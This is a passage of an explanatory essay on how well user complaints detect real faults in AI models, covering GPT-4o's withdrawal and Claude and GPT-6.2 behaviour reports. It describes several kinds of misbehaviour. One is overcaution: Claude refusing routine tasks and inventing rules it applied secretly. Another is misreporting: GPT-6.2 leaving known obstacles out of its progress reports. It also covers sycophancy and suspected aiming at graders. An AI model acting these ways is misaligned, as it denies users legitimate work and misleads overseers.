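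Users may not have noticed this particular fault, because they had been complaining since early March and the instruction was in place for only four days. Their complaints gave engineers a reason to look, and the engineers found an additional problem. The 3% drop may be due to chance. If a company runs 20 evaluations, and each has a 5% chance of showing a drop when nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Anthropic hasn't said how many evaluations it ran or given a margin of error. But scores on the same evaluation fell for two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

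### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

Many of GPT-4o's admirers wanted OpenAI to bring back a manner that the company considered partly a fault, whereas Anthropic's users had wanted a fault fixed. In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to GPT-4o. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers.

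GPT-5 did better on the qualities that had caused trouble in April. OpenAI said that it reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Many GPT-4o users nevertheless found the new model cold.

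Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University studied 1,482 English-language posts from the protest, written by 381 accounts on X over nine days. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, about 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% showed emotional attachment. Some people had named the model and felt they had lost a friend. One wrote that they didn't care if the new model was smarter, because many smart people are unpleasant too.

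Lai concluded that anger about losing the choice also drove the protest, which work and attachment did not fully explain. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" most heavily included demands for rights of some kind, compared with 15% of posts that used few or no such words. Expressions of grief were about equally common whatever the wording. The numbers were small, and the sample included only people who had joined the discussion, so the study can explain why some people protested but not how common their feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

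OpenAI then tried to make GPT-5 warmer. It announced that the model would add small touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy (quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, 2025). A Digital Trends writer noticed little change except more emoji (*OpenAI just made GPT-5 friendlier, but will that stop user complaints?*).

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. When OpenAI answered questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1 that November, users objected that the company was sending some of their messages to a model other than the one they had picked. The session drew more than 1,200 comments, mostly critical. The forum mostly attracts unusually engaged and technical users,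 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.1 Reddit AMA unraveled into a full‑blown karma massacre*.

OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that requests for warmth and help with creative ideas had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people would have liked to use it, since only subscribers could choose it and they had to look for it. If the figure is a share of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it amounts to about 800,000 people.

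Low use may not have been the only reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. A support group had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o. These reports don't establish that the model caused the harm in each case. A man in Arizona, however, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

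People who missed GPT-4o knew best whether they liked talking to it, even if GPT-5 scored better. But liking it didn't show that it was good for them. The qualities they praised, such as warmth and matching the user's mood, overlapped with those that worried OpenAI. Losing the model could have deprived one user of a useful way to sketch stories and made another safer.

More than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users* (2026). Developers could still build the model into their own software, but critics said the remaining version lacked the conversational depth of the one they had used in ChatGPT. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the campaign was still running in October. By then some supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights,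 the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it. One complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o old enough to retire but too valuable to release. Developers were due to lose access to the earliest version on 23 October and, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), will lose GPT-4o altogether on 14 January 2027.

In November 2026, OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-5.6 drew a similar reaction. Blake (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that the model's fans consider its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. Yet the non-profit laboratory Transluce had found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. So people may become attached to a model's manner even when it flatters them less, perhaps partly because they are used to it.

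### Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Users of newer models have often complained about the opposite of flattery. In July 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Pourquoi Claude Sonnet 5 refuse-t-il parfois d'exécuter les commandes des utilisateurs ?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 beat its predecessor on standard benchmarks but was drawing many complaints on Reddit, including that it refused simple tasks and constantly argued with users. One user said it had accused them of planning fraud when they asked it to match invoices with purchase orders, a routine accounting task. Others said it lost track of a conversation after two or three messages.

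Punto Informatico interpreted these reports as a sign that an attempt to reduce flattery had gone too far. That is plausible, since a developer who rewards disagreement could easily get too much of it. But part of the evidence came from a user who had asked the model about its own instructions and concluded that a request to be honest and offer corrections was making it hostile. A model's explanation of its behaviour may sound likely without being true. Some of the habits were also not new, since earlier Claude models had told users to go to bed. Anthropic hadn't commented when Tom's Hardware published its article, so these remain user reports.

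Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026) shows why a single report can mislead. Claude refused to help the writer with a story in which aliens bring lost texts that cast doubt on religious claims, even after the writer explained several times that it was fiction. When the writer repeated the prompts in a new conversation, Claude agreed. The inconsistency is a fair complaint, but someone who tried only once could have concluded that Claude always allows such stories or that it never does.

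People disagreed about several qualities of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that Astra's writing is more direct and specific, with less filler, and reports record scores on tests of professional and scientific work. Every's team disagreed about the writing, but a user quoted by thezvi found Astra much stronger than the leading Claude models at writing clearly, which is different from writing an enjoyable essay.

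Every's complaint about unfinished software may come partly from the model's default behaviour. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's guide says that Astra may suggest a next step and wait for approval when it is unclear what the user wants. The guide recommends telling it to make reasonable assumptions and keep working. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt* similarly told Astra to ask no questions and make its own design decisions, and got a family planning website they said they would use. This suggests that the prompt may account for some of the disagreement, though one success on a fairly simple site doesn't prove Every wrong.

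thezvi describes Astra as very intelligent but poor at working out what users want, and suspects that it aims for whatever an AI grader will score highly. No experiment has tested that explanation. A related concern does have some formal support. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A user who felt that Astra's progress reports were too rosy would have had a point.

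### Complaints with no confirmed fault

The cases that companies have explained make users look perceptive, but companies rarely publish an investigation that found nothing. To know how much a surge in complaints means, one would need to know:

share of surges with a real fault = surges with a real fault ÷ all surges

Nobody has counted the surges of user complaints, so we don't know what share were justified. Suppose that companies have confirmed faults after three of them. That would be three-quarters of the total if there were four surges but only a tenth if there were 30, although the share would be higher if some of the other 27 had causes that nobody found.

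Some complaints have led to no confirmed fault. In 2023, many users said that OpenAI had made GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied making major changes. The Decoder mentions the common explanation that people notice more flaws once a model stops being new and impressive. Users made similar complaints about Claude in August 2024. In September 2026, some said that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reported a different result from five test prompts. Five prompts are too few to settle the question, though the independent studies also found newer models safer than GPT-4o.

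Users may be right about a problem that nobody has confirmed. Both of Anthropic's confirmed cases looked like ordinary complaints for weeks. If the 2025 complaints had died down before Anthropic began investigating in late August, they might now be considered a false alarm. It is also impossible to tell from complaints how many faults users never notice.

The latest dispute about Claude shows how quickly people form a theory about the cause of a bad result. In late November 2026, some users accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their work, especially AI research. РБК-Україна's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a founder who said that Claude had invented an ethical rule and secretly applied it to a dating service. Anthropic denied any sabotage but said that Claude can be overcautious and stick too rigidly to rules it has made up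 during a long task.

With that answer, Anthropic accepted part of the complaint. It also acknowledged an error that affected answers in Fable 5's first two days, and said it had deliberately limited some of Fable 5.2's abilities in AI research. Users may therefore have noticed real behaviour but misjudged the intention behind it. Some had questioned Claude and treated its apologies as confessions. Drew Breunig, who runs another company, replied that such apologies prove nothing, because a model almost always apologises after a failed session, even when its decision was right.

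Companies could check how reliable complaints are by comparing complaint rates among users who were and weren't affected by a fault. In Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server. If they complained far more often than the other 70%, users were detecting the fault. If the two groups complained at about the same rate, most of the complaints were probably about something else. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't include this comparison, and the company's privacy rules might have made it difficult.

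Users can gather better evidence by saving a prompt and running it several times before and after a suspected change. A model that normally fails a task one time in ten has about a 26% chance of failing at least twice in ten attempts, even if nothing has changed. Six failures would very rarely happen by chance. Anthropic said people helped it find the faults of spring 2026 by sending feedback through Claude Code or posting specific, reproducible examples.
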